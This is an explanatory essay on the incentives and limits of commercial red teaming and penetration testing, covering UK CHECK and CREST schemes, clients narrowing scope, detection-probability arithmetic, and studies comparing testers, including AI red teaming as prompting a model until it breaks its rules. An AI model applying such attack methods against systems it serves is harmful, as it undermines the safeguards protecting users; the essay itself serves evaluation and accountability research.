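# Incentives and quality limits of commercial third-party red teaming of AI

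## What a paid red-team test is and what it can show

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it or provoking it into failure, as an adversary would. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "blue team" fought an enemy "red team". Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers took it from there. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI red teaming as a group of testers trying to "break" a language model. They learn what the model is not supposed to do, then keep prompting it, changing tactics, until it does one of those things.

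AI companies red-team their models with their own staff and with outside firms, and the documents they publish with a new model often cite the outside firms' results as evidence of safety. The company usually chooses and pays the tester. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A customer or regulator who reads that an outside firm tested a model and found nothing serious therefore has to ask how much evidence of safety that result provides.

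Penetration testing is older than AI red teaming and better documented. A penetration test is a contracted, time-limited attempt to find and exploit security weaknesses in an organisation's computer systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares it to a health check meant to catch high blood pressure before it does any harm. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) draws on interviews with 54 testers, clients and scheme administrators, mostly in Britain. It distinguishes a penetration test from a vulnerability scan, which is largely automated, and from a red team exercise, which runs longer and may allow phishing or physical entry. These categories blur in practice, and interviewees often complained of firms that sold scans as penetration tests.

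### One engagement from scoping to report

Under its CHECK scheme, the NCSC approves firms to test British public bodies and critical infrastructure. The scheme's rules cover a test stage by stage, which makes it a convenient example.

A paid test starts with a meeting between the tester and the client. Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), they must agree on the system, the threats to counter, the technologies involved and the types of test. These terms, along with the time and access allowed, make up the scope. The client's risk owners explain their concerns, its technical staff show where its own network ends, and the lead tester explains what testing a full assessment would need. Both sides must also agree on a realistic amount of time. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) repeats this point for clients.

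NCSC says that if a client asks for a test that will not help it understand its weaknesses, the tester must explain this and suggest something better. If the client insists, the report must record both the advice and the decision. If the client wants a critical component left alone, perhaps because a crash would be too costly, the tester must look for another way to assess it, such as checking its version and patch numbers against known vulnerabilities.

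The client and the testing firm then agree on a contract and permissions. NIST (2008), the American standards agency, uses the term "rules of engagement" for the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties agree on before a test starts. In the British market that Knowles and colleagues studied, a firm typically sent a questionnaire, wrote a proposal, negotiated over it and got a signature. Many firms also had the client sign a statement that it had legal authority to let them attack the systems. MHCLG, the British ministry for housing and local government, tells its staff to prepare for a test by creating temporary accounts for the testers, letting their internet addresses through, warning service providers and handing over a list of approved recipients for the report.

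Testers gather information and look for weaknesses, and in some engagements they exploit one to get further in, then repeat the process from there. NCSC requires them to prioritise the areas of greatest risk and to test for all obvious potential vulnerabilities within the scope. MHCLG expects the lead tester to raise critical flaws during the test, without waiting for the report. Exploitation is rarer than readers might expect from the word "penetration". Some of the firms in the interviews by default stopped short of it and argued, in one tester's words, "on the balance of probability" that an attack would work. Testers blamed nervous clients, and some also blamed short engagements.

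After cleaning up, the tester writes the report. Clients often see a draft first, which lets them correct mistakes, such as a misread configuration, but also lets them ask for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues' plan for AI audits would give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. That distinction is harder to maintain in practice, when the tester is dealing with a client who may not renew the contract.

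The final CHECK report must state what was in and out of scope, list any restrictions the client imposed, and rate each vulnerability. If the tester lowers a severity rating, the report must explain why. NCSC also gets a copy, or can ask for one if the system is highly classified, which makes some clients uncomfortable. These terms are unusually strict. CREST, the main British industry body, did not audit its members' reports when Knowles and colleagues studied the matter. After making repairs, the client can pay for a retest or check the repairs itself. Clients often can't do their own checks, however, because few firms gave them the means to reproduce a flaw. One tester called leaving that material out a "business decision".

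AI red teaming has the same basic structure with less paperwork. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It reduces most exercises to four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse what they find. No equivalent of the CHECK standard governs these steps. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no established best practices.

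### Why clients buy tests

Some clients buy a test to find flaws they can fix, and others to satisfy a rule. NIST's guide to security testing (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) lists both finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance among the uses of a test. Compliance is a large part of the market. The payment card industry requires firms that handle card data to commission or conduct a penetration test at least once a year, and British public bodies need a CHECK test to join the government's shared network. In AI, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose information about adversarial testing.

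Another motive for testing is reassurance. Brundage and colleagues expect developers who pass rigorous audits to have an edge with government buyers, investors and insurers. They treat this motive as separate from making systems safer, and note that the two usually, but not always, call for the same practices.

A long list of findings should please a client who wants to fix flaws, but it is a problem for one who needs a certificate or a sentence for a press release. Knowles and colleagues cite earlier work on the contradiction between clients, who want results they can advertise, and testers, who want to find flaws. One tester told them that clients were after a tick in the box and "resent any issues found". In its guide for buyers, NCSC strongly encourages them to see the test as a tool for improving security and warns against the "tick-box exercise", which suggests that some buyers treat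 it as one.

The same test can therefore be useful for fixing flaws but nearly worthless for reassurance. If testers find ten flaws and the developer fixes them, the system has ten fewer flaws, however many the testers missed, but reassurance depends on the ones they missed.

### Who counts as a third party

Outside testers have very different ties to the company they test, and the usual terms don't distinguish them well. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, gives the definitions auditors use. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the examiner is a contractual counterparty, such as a government department buying software, or someone that counterparty hires. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an ostensibly independent body. A red-teaming firm hired by the developer fits none of these neatly. The paper notes that some people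 would call such a consultant a third party, though payment from the developer may disqualify the work as external oversight.

Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, uses a looser scale in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025). It runs from company teams, which have the most expertise and the deepest access, to users, journalists and researchers, who bring numbers, variety and the most independence. Longpre places the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's red-teaming network, a pool of outside experts whom the company solicits, in the middle as "second party". Six months earlier, however, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad had described the same network as one of the company's forms of third-party evaluation, at a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

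OpenAI is not the only organisation to use "third-party" broadly. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, applies the term both to specialists who add to a developer's own testing capacity and to METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate models with their own methods. Knowles and colleagues use it for hired penetration testers. A reader who sees "third-party tested" in a company document can therefore conclude little more than that the testers were not employees.

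"Commissioned tester" is a plainer name for an outsider whom the client chooses and pays. "Independent evaluator" can then mean an outside tester that the developer does not pay. The UK institute fits that definition because it is a government body, but Longpre still puts it in the middle, presumably because it tests unreleased models by arrangement with the companies that make them.

### How much a clean report shows

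A serious flaw has to pass three gates before anyone reads about it. Let *c* be the chance that the flaw lies within the scope, *s* the chance that the testers find it if it does, and *r* the chance that they report it if they find it. Each chance is conditional on the step before, so they multiply, and the product is the detection probability:

d = c × s × r

Now let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw, and suppose that testers never report a flaw that does not exist. A clean report, meaning one that contains no serious finding within its scope, can come about in two ways. Either the flaw exists and the test missed it, which has probability p(1−d), or there is no flaw, which has probability 1−p. The chance that a flaw exists despite the clean report is then

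p(1−d) / (p(1−d) + 1−p)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, so p = 0.5. If the scope covers 60% of such flaws, the testers find half of those in scope, and 80% of what they find reaches the report, then d = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. The reports reveal flaws in 120 of the flawed models and miss the other 380. With the 500 sound models, that makes 880 clean reports, 43% of which belong to models with a serious flaw. A clean report therefore lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 43%.

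A much better test, with c = s = 0.9 and r = 1, has a detection probability of 0.81. Only 95 of the 595 clean reports now go to flawed models, so the chance that a model with a clean report has a hidden flaw falls to 16%. The table adds a test with perfect testers and full reporting but the same narrow scope as the weak one, and shows how the results change when the reader starts from a different *p*. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm.

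| Test | d | Flaw remains, if p was 10% | If p was 50% | If p was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (c = 0.6, s = 0.5, r = 0.8) | 0.24 | 8% | 43% | 87% |
| Narrow scope, otherwise perfect (c = 0.6, s = r = 1) | 0.60 | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| Strong (c = s = 0.9, r = 1) | 0.81 | 2% | 16% | 63% |

Because the factors multiply, *d* can never exceed the smallest of them. Even the best testers cannot make up for a scope that leaves out four flaws in ten. In practice, each factor falls short for a different reason: clients narrow the scope, different teams find different flaws in the same target, and findings stay private. A tester's position between in-house and independent also affects *d*, because close access mostly raises *s*, while independence mostly protects *c* and *r*. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders free of conflicts of interest often lack the access they need.

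The reader's initial estimate matters as much as the test. A reader who already thought a serious flaw unlikely ends up at 8% after the weak test and may feel reassured by it, though nearly all of that confidence came from the initial estimate. If *p* is 1, no clean report can lower it. This case is plausible, since Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argued at the Stanford workshop that vulnerabilities are unavoidable in any system. If so, asking whether a system has a flaw is useless, and what a test can show depends entirely on where one sets the threshold for "serious".

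The reporting factor *r* also depends on the reader. A client normally gets the full report, so its *r* may be close to 1. For a customer who sees only a summary, or a sentence in a launch document, the same test has a lower *r* and therefore a lower *d*. A serious finding that the final text presents as minor also counts as a reporting failure.

If a test never raises false alarms, a reported flaw is proof whatever the size of *d*, even if the test was rushed and narrow in scope. Real testers do raise false alarms, especially when they infer a weakness without exploiting it, which is why NCSC tells them to confirm each vulnerability wherever possible. If the weak test wrongly flags one sound system in a hundred, a reported flaw still raises the probability that the system is flawed from 50% to 96%, while a clean report lowers it only to 43%.

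CSET says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A clean report is still evidence that there is no serious flaw, as long as *d*, the chance that the test would find such a flaw if it existed, is above zero. The report multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by 1−d, which is 0.76 for the weak test and 0.19 for the strong one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore goes a little too far, taken literally, when it lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common mistakes in safety arguments. The mistake is quoting a clean report without giving readers a way to estimate *d*.

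### What changes when the target is an AI model

A language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, whereas an open port on a server is usually still open a minute later. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that evaluators can't run a test once and declare the system verified, because the same input can produce different outputs by chance. This directly affects *s*. If an attack works once in 100 attempts, independently each time, a tester who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. The tester would need roughly 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. A public service that receives the same attack a million times will let it through about 10,000 times.

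AI testers also need to be told what counts as a failure. In a penetration test this is usually clear, because the tester either got into the payroll database or did not. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Whether something is a flaw therefore depends on a policy, often one the developer wrote. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, describes the practice's main aim as covering a system's whole "harm surface". It also reports the criticism that in-house testing favours the developer's own classification of harms over the ones users might name. A hired firm has the same problem if it works from the developer's list. Harms missing from that list lower *c* even if nobody refused the testers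 anything.

Most red-team exercises test a model on its own, but people use models inside products that connect them to search engines, company files and other services. CSET points out that red teaming the model alone will not reveal failures that come from those connections.

Finally, the model may change after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. Suppose a strong test has brought the chance of a serious flaw down to 16%, and each later update has a 10% chance of adding a new one and fixes no existing ones. The chance rises to 24% after one update and 39% after three, which is close to what it was right after the weak test. The payment card industry requires a new penetration test after any significant change to a system. Brundage and colleagues similarly want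 AI audit findings to carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

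## Narrowed scope in the UK penetration testing market

Clients control the scope of a test more directly than any other part of it. In 46 interviews, Knowles and colleagues asked 54 people across the British market how clients use that control. The interviewees included 32 people from 22 testing firms, 15 from 12 client organisations and nine from the bodies that run the industry's schemes and standards. Two people belonged to both the first and last groups. Five of the client interviewees worked in local government, and others worked for a financial institution or for firms with fewer than ten staff. Ten of the testers worked for firms approved under the government's CHECK scheme.

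The study has several limits. All but two of the testers worked in Britain, and the researchers did not compare what people said in interviews with contracts or test reports. Some interviews ran out of time before every topic came up. The British Standards Institution was a partner in the research, and the researchers concluded that the industry needed more standards. The partnership is no reason to doubt the interviews, but it may have affected which complaints got the most attention.

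### What clients said about other clients

Several clients who had to buy CHECK tests told the researchers that their peers deliberately narrowed the scope to make testers less likely to find anything. The clients blamed the scheme's "punitive nature". Two testers from CHECK firms said they had also heard of this practice.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Nobody in the study admitted to narrowing a test, and Knowles and colleagues do not say how many clients accused others of it. Those clients also had a grievance against the scheme, and claiming that it drives others to cheat is one way to complain about it. Testers negotiate the scopes, so they should be better witnesses, but only two mentioned the practice, both second-hand. However, few clients would admit to this in an interview, so we can infer little from the lack of admissions. The interviews show that people inside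 the market found the practice believable, but not how common it was.

The earlier *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2015) contains the same finding, but it draws on the same interviews, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

One client instead wanted a wide CHECK test, because one test of everything costs less than a compulsory test of some systems plus a voluntary test of the rest. The drawback is that every flaw then goes into the compulsory report, which makes the client look worse than a neighbour who tested less.

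### Why a penalty shrinks the test

The penalty came from the rules of the Public Services Network (PSN), the government's shared network. Councils depend on it for tasks such as exchanging housing-benefit data with the Department for Work and Pensions. An organisation had to send the report of its health check (the public sector's name for a penetration test) to the officials who granted the connection.

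In late 2013 those officials were enforcing the rules strictly. Computer Weekly's *Councils threatened with disconnection from PSN in escalating security row* describes a "zero tolerance" approach, letters threatening to cut councils off, and one London council that came within hours of disconnection. By then, 370 of 588 organisations had completed the compliance process. East Ayrshire Council reported in February 2014 that the Cabinet Office, the department in charge, had also widened the scope of the health check. So the government was asking councils to test more while increasing the risk that they would be disconnected for what the tests found.

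The written rules were milder, at least by 2017. Under that year's version of the government's guide, *Apply for a Public Services Network (PSN) connection compliance certificate*, an applicant with "critical" or "high" findings must either show that it has fixed them or submit a plan. The plan must include specific actions, start and finish dates, a named owner and an explanation of how the organisation will avoid the same problem in future. Officials can withdraw a certificate and, in extreme cases, require an organisation to disconnect. A serious finding therefore means work, expense and some embarrassment for a council, but only occasionally leads to disconnection.

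Even a modest penalty can change what a client chooses to test. Suppose a client is deciding whether to add one more system to a compulsory test. Let *q* be the chance that the testers find a serious flaw in it, *B* the value to the client of learning about that flaw, *F* the cost of having it appear in the official report, and *t* the price of the extra testing. If the certificate is available either way, adding the system pays only when

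q(B − F) > t

If *F* is larger than *B*, the left side is negative and the client would turn down the extra testing even if it were free. The loss grows with *q*, so the client has most reason to leave out the systems it considers most likely to have a serious finding. If *B* is £20,000 and *F* is £30,000, adding a system with a 2% chance of a serious finding costs the client an expected £200 on top of the tester's fee, while adding one with a 50% chance costs an expected £5,000 on top of the fee.

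The share of systems in scope can therefore be a very misleading measure of coverage. Imagine a council with 100 systems. Ten are old, each with a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and the other 90 have a 2% chance each. The expected number of flawed systems is five among the old ones and 1.8 among the rest. A test that leaves out only the ten old systems covers 90% of the systems but just 26% of the expected flawed systems. In the formula for the detection probability, *c* would be 0.26. These figures, like the ones in pounds, are invented.

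A client that narrows the official test can still pay for a second, private test of the systems it left out, and so get *B* without *F*. Some clients may have done this, since the client who preferred a wide scope was comparing it with this arrangement. In that case, the people misled are those who rely on the official report.

Dropping the penalty would not necessarily have been better, because councils with no deadline and no threat might have tested widely and then fixed very little. Computer Weekly reported that Falkirk Council stopped staff from reaching its systems remotely rather than risk disconnection, so the threat clearly changed behaviour, though it may not have improved security. A council could also reduce its exposure to the penalty by testing less, which was cheaper than repairing anything.

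### Restrictions on how testers may attack

A system can be in scope but tested only lightly. Some firms that stopped short of exploitation did only a basic check. For example, a tester would type a single apostrophe into a web form that might pass text straight to a database, and see whether the database returned an error. Some clients refused exploitation but gave the tester a login so that the test could continue from inside as if exploitation had worked.

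Giving the tester a login is a sensible compromise, because the tester can still examine what an intruder could do next. More is lost when the tester types an apostrophe into a form, sees signs of an SQL injection flaw, and stops without exploiting it. Testers complained that the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities ignored chains, in which several medium weaknesses add up to a serious one. A tester who never exploits the first weakness will often miss the rest of the chain.

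Some testers welcomed the move away from exploitation. One recalled that only five or ten years earlier, firms had launched attack programs en masse, without aiming them at the software in use or fully knowing what was in them. Others thought the move had gone too far. Some said engagements had become too short to try out an attack program safely before using it on a client. Another said that even experienced testers could not meet a well-known public standard for testing web applications in the time clients were willing to pay for.

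Clients also intervened in social engineering tests, in which testers try to trick staff into giving away access. Testers searched public sources such as social media to work out whom an attacker might approach, then proposed scenarios to the client. In several cases, the client responded with a different list of people. For example, a tester might have found useful material about a senior executive, and the client would ask them to target someone more junior. This spares the executive some embarrassment, but the test then targets someone whose failure is more comfortable for the client instead of the person the research identified.

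There can be decent reasons for such changes. Firms disagreed about whether to give clients the names of staff who fell for a trick, and two of them described clients who wanted names for what looked like dubious purposes. Most testers described complicated negotiations before any social engineering, often involving the client's personnel department. Still, if the client picks the targets, the result is weak evidence of how the organisation would fare against an attacker who picks his own.

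### Buying a test without being able to judge it

Competition might correct some of this by moving business from careless firms to careful ones, but only if buyers can tell them apart. One client said it almost felt as if "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Firms used the same words for different services, and clients often could not distinguish between bidders, even when some had CHECK or CREST approval.

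Testers complained in turn that clients did not understand what they needed, gave bidders little chance to discuss it, and chose mostly on price, which some testers attributed to clients wanting to tick a box. Both complaints can be true. Suppose one firm offers ten days of manual work, another offers three days with an automated scanner, and both call the result a penetration test. A buyer who can't tell the difference will take the cheaper three-day bid, and so will one who can but needs only a certificate.

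Buyers may not discover afterwards that a test was poor, because a clean report from a poor tester looks much like one from a good tester, and is more welcome than a list of faults. In the interviews, small clients had the highest opinion of the reports they received, while large clients, who usually had more technical staff, saw much more variation. It seems more likely that the small clients could not recognise a bad report than that they were lucky in their suppliers.

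Clients able to judge the quality of reports were often scathing. One described reports as "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format" (Nessus is a vulnerability scanner), but another had been "very impressed". Testers were satisfied with their own reports and mostly disapproved of other testers' reports, which suggests some caution about both judgments.

Part of the variation arose because each firm had assembled its own method from public guides. Sixteen of the 32 testers mentioned OWASP, a community project on web security, and ten mentioned a rival manual. Some of these answers sounded to the researchers like attempts to show that the firm had any outside influences. To rate severity, some firms used the standard numerical score, some used their own version of it, and others wrote "high", "medium" or "low". Clients therefore struggled to compare one firm's results with another's,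 or this year's with last year's. Testers strongly opposed a compulsory rating system because they saw their own ratings as part of what they were selling.

Only seven testers, from six firms, said their reports included any analysis of why a flaw had arisen. Without this analysis, clients tend to patch only the machine named in the report, and testers find the same kind of flaw at the next annual test. Testers blamed clients for this, with some justification, but few testing firms were doing much to change it.

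Most reports also lacked a proof of concept, a short demonstration of a flaw that is sometimes a single command the client can run before and after the fix. Only nine testers, from seven firms, said their reports included one. One tester called the omission a "business decision." Another said firms typically produce the material anyway because they need it for the retest, for which they usually charge extra. Omitting it therefore saves firms little work and protects their retest sales.

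Clients wanted the material needed to reproduce flaws because repairs often later failed. Testers could defend withholding it on the ground that working attack code is dangerous in careless hands, but those in the study do not seem to have relied on that argument. It also would not justify withholding material in milder cases, where a single harmless query shows whether the flaw is still there.

### When a narrow scope is reasonable

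Many limits on scope exist for practical or legal reasons rather than to hide flaws. A test can crash a live service, and a hospital or a benefits office may reasonably refuse to take that risk during working hours. Some systems belong to someone else. Testers often discovered during their first survey of a network that an outside company ran the client's mail server, and they had to stop until that company gave permission, because testing without it could be a crime. To save money, a client with a thousand laptops will usually have only a sample tested.

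The purpose of a test can also justify a narrow scope. The PSN's officials wanted to know whether an organisation would endanger the shared network. A council could apply to connect all or only some of its systems, and testing just the systems that connect is a fair way to answer that question. The narrow scope becomes a problem when people assume the certificate covers more than the test did. MHCLG's *Cyber Security in Local Government Pre-Discovery* (2020) found that some of the people its researchers spoke to believed a council with PSN approval was "cyber secure".

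A year later the ministry had evidence against that belief. MHCLG Digital's *The cyber support teams technical remediation and support activities* (2021) reports that all the councils in its support sessions had undergone a health check in 2020 and had comprehensive plans for correcting the faults, yet all needed improvement across the areas that the ministry's team assessed. One common weakness was that most councils kept logs of network events but had no central system to analyse them automatically. The ministry concluded that the scope of health checks needed continual development. Such gaps can arise without anyone deliberately narrowing the scope, because a search for exploitable flaws can easily miss a council's inability to notice an intruder.

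Confusion probably caused some of the variation in scope. At the time of the interviews, the Cabinet Office's advice on scoping a health check ran to four pages, only two of which had any content, and clients asked for more. The later government guidance, *IT Health Check (ITHC)*, last updated in 2022, sets a minimum scope that covers internet-facing systems, remote access for staff, suppliers' connections, wireless networks, and how the organisation sets up and updates its machines. A large organisation may scan a representative sample of at least 10% of its estate.

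That floor deals with the crudest kind of narrowing but does less about rare flaws. A sample of 100 from a council's 1,000 laptops will include a faulty set-up that they all share, but a random sample of that size will miss a fault on one neglected machine nine times out of ten. If the council chooses the sample itself, it may know which machine to leave out.

A payment system that testers avoided for fear of crashing it is as untested as one the client excluded out of shame, so a clean report is no evidence that either is secure. The reason for an exclusion does affect how many flaws the excluded part is likely to have. Exclusions for safety or ownership may fall on good and bad systems alike, but a client who wants to avoid findings will exclude the bad ones.

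### What CHECK and CREST did about quality

CHECK's managers had some control over quality even at the time of the interviews. CESG, the agency that then ran the scheme, reviewed the reports it received. It also held an annual audit, for which each firm submitted two examples of the work that best showed its technical ability. Because firms chose the examples, the audit revealed rather little about the quality of work an ordinary client got. The NCSC's *Service Provision Guidelines*, an older set of rules for the scheme, also allowed officials to sit in on selected tests and required firms to declare any commercial interest in the systems they were testing. The customer still paid for the test, and the NCSC was not a party to the contract.

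The present rules are stronger. NCSC now samples firms' work at random throughout the year, so firms no longer choose which work it reviews. Its 2024 standard includes exploitation in the minimum evaluation, so firms can no longer leave it out by default. Firms must explain in the final report any sampling or other strategy that reduced the ideal scope. However, NCSC shares the results of its quality checks only with the testing firm, so buyers can tell that a firm is still in the scheme but not whether its reports were excellent or barely passed.

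Two testers from a CREST member firm told Knowles and colleagues that CREST should audit reports. In 2023, CREST published a minimum specification, the "CREST Defensible Penetration Test". It requires accredited firms, suitably qualified people who have signed a code of conduct, and a formal sign-off at the end (CREST, 2023). The report must list exclusions and restrictions. It "should" also give the client enough information to understand and replicate each flaw, which addresses the complaint about missing proofs of concept. CREST presents this as part of a minimum set of expectations, but its glossary defines "should" as a recommendation, so a firm that wants to protect its retest work has some room to argue that it can leave this information out.

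CREST decided not to set a standard for scope. Its working groups spent hundreds of hours on the question and concluded that no single definition could suit every target, from a mobile phone to an aircraft carrier. The tester must describe the full range of ways someone could attack the system, then agree with the client on what to test. In CREST's example, a test of a web application would meet the specification whether it covered the whole environment or only the function that decides what each user may do. CREST concedes that this leaves room for "market failure to continue". For web and mobile applications, it offers a separate programme, based on OWASP's standards, that defines the scope more closely.

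CREST's glossary explains "defensible" as reasonable assurance that the way a test was conducted will be "resistant to legal challenge". A buyer who might have to answer to a court or an insurer after a breach has good reason to want that. But it gives the buyer a much stronger motive to insist on qualified testers and proper paperwork than to include in the test the system most likely to fail.

The main reforms of 2025 and 2026 concern testers' qualifications and the quality of their reports. According to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, CHECK team leaders needed a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council by 31 March 2025, and team members by 31 March 2026. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, adds that the NCSC now reviews more reports, more often, after finding too many "tool output dumps".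 A team leader whose reports fall short may lose CHECK status. Cradduck was writing for Pen Test Partners, which sells CHECK tests and benefits if buyers think the scheme is demanding, but the admission that many reports were still little more than scanner output reflects poorly on the industry. It also shows that the problem clients had complained about a decade earlier persisted.

Better testers and stricter reviews should raise the chance of finding a flaw that is in scope, but the client still agrees the scope and pays for the test. The test is also still compulsory for some clients. Open Council Network's *Procurement of IT Health Check and vulnerability scanning services* (2025) records a council buying its annual health check in October 2025 because its PSN connection required one. The 2022 guidance tells central government to use a CHECK firm, but lets councils and other public bodies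 hire testers approved by CREST or two smaller schemes, and the NCSC's reviews cover only CHECK reports.

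## Differences between testers given the same target

A client can agree to a generous scope and still get a poor test, because the result depends on who does the testing. In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security professionals, who described a typical penetration test as one or two people working for five to ten days. The client can't tell from their report what other testers would have found. To find out, a few companies and researchers have given several testers the same target and compared their reports.

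### Freelancers and professionals

The cheapest of these experiments appears in an undated blog post, *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*. Its writer built a web login form with two critical flaws that an automated scan would miss, and hired seven freelancers to test it for $20 to $400 each. The first flaw was a misspelled "Set-Cooki" header, which browsers ignore, but anyone who set that cookie by hand became an administrator. The second was a fixed password hidden in a scrambled database query that the server included in its response.

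Five of the seven testers found neither flaw. The $40 tester got past the login using the second flaw but reported the wrong cause, and the $400 tester found the misspelt header but not the password. One freelancer ran a malicious script that the writer had left in the response as a trap. All seven had overwhelmingly positive reviews on the marketplace where the writer hired them, which fits what British clients said about being unable to judge the tests they bought. The experiment is a weak measure of professional testing, though, because the target had only two flaws, both puzzles the writer had devised, and the writer estimated that a proper test costs at least $1,000.

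*XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reports a larger comparison run by XBOW, a company that sells an automated tester. Outside firms wrote 104 exercises, each with a hidden "flag" that proves success, and XBOW gave five professionals 40 hours to solve as many as they could. The most senior, a principal tester, solved 85%, and the next in rank solved 59%. Together, the five solved 91 exercises (87.5%), about three more than the principal solved alone. XBOW's product also solved 85%, in 28 minutes.

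The testers had 40 hours for 104 exercises, or about 23 minutes each, so their scores partly measure speed. Because each exercise had a flag, they also knew that there was something to find and when they had found it, unlike in a test of a real system. XBOW, which De Moor founded, had a commercial interest in the humans doing badly. Still, the weaker testers solved almost nothing that the strongest had missed, so a client who hired only the strongest would have lost very little.

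The pattern was quite different on a real network. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a live university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each had up to ten hours of active work. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, but individuals found between 3 and 13, so even the best tester found little more than a quarter of them. Most of the ten found the same two flaws, while most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people.

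The results probably differ from XBOW's because the targets were different. XBOW's testers all worked through one list, whereas the university's testers had to choose where to look among thousands of machines. One of them noted a vulnerable directory server, which other testers reported, but never went back to it. The weaker testers relied heavily on automated tools and did not check the output.

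Testers also disagreed about how serious their findings were. Three of them reported the same default password on a set of remote-control devices. One rated it critical, one high and one informational, while the researchers rated it critical. A tester who finds a serious flaw can therefore still produce a clean report by misjudging its severity.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their test was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks, and that ten people are too few for statistical tests. They also acknowledge that the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The top scorer had done a good deal of reconnaissance before the timed test began. The ranking also depends on the scoring, which rewarded technically difficult attacks. On severity alone, the top scorer would have come third among the ten. Four authors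 had ties to Gray Swan AI, which sells tests of AI systems, and OpenAI gave the project an unrestricted gift. These connections matter more for the study's comparison of humans with AI agents than for the differences among the human testers.

The largest experiment, reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), matched 40 testers into 20 pairs of similar experience and gave each person eight hours with an identical copy of one network. Only one member of each pair could use an AI assistant. Among the 20 unaided testers, the median was 2 findings and the mean 5.6, because a few people found many. All 20 broke into the outer zone of the network, but only three got any result on the internal machines behind it.

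A client who picked one of those unaided testers at random would have had an 85% chance of getting a report with nothing about the internal machines. Hiring two would have cut that chance to 72%, and hiring five to 40%. A normal engagement should do better, because this test lasted only eight hours and used a single artificial network. But all 20 testers had the same scope and the same time, so neither explains why their results differed.

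The flaws found in a target also depend on the technique used. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied four techniques to OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. The two manual techniques were planned test cases and free exploration by a tester, and the two automated ones were tools that attack the running system and tools that scan its source code. Source-code scanning found the most flaws and free exploration found more severe ones, but each technique found flaws that the other three missed. Students did much of the work on this one system, so professionals might find flaws at different rates. A hired tester without access to the source code could not use source-code scanning, the most productive technique in the study.

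### Estimating what everyone missed

Two testers' reports contain a clue to what neither found. Suppose A finds 12 flaws, B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10, which suggests that A finds about 60% of flaws. If A's 12 are 60% of the total, the total is 20. In general, if the testers find *a* and *b* flaws and share *m*, the estimate is

N = a × b / m

If one tester finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about four remain unseen. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method to biologists who used it to count fish and waterfowl.

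The calculation assumes that the testers search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, but some real flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, which each of two testers has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each tester finds 20 flaws, and they share 16.4, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. The testers have found 23.6 between them, so the estimate suggests that they missed less than one flaw, but they actually missed 16.4.

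Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, provide data for checking the estimate against a known total. They gave AI agents 265 real code changes, each containing a known flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and its older GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 208 flaws. The two models found 206 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed two, but they missed 59.

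The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one tester specialises in web applications and the other in networks, because few of their findings will overlap. The two successful freelancers found one flaw each, with no overlap, so the estimate is infinite for a form with two flaws.

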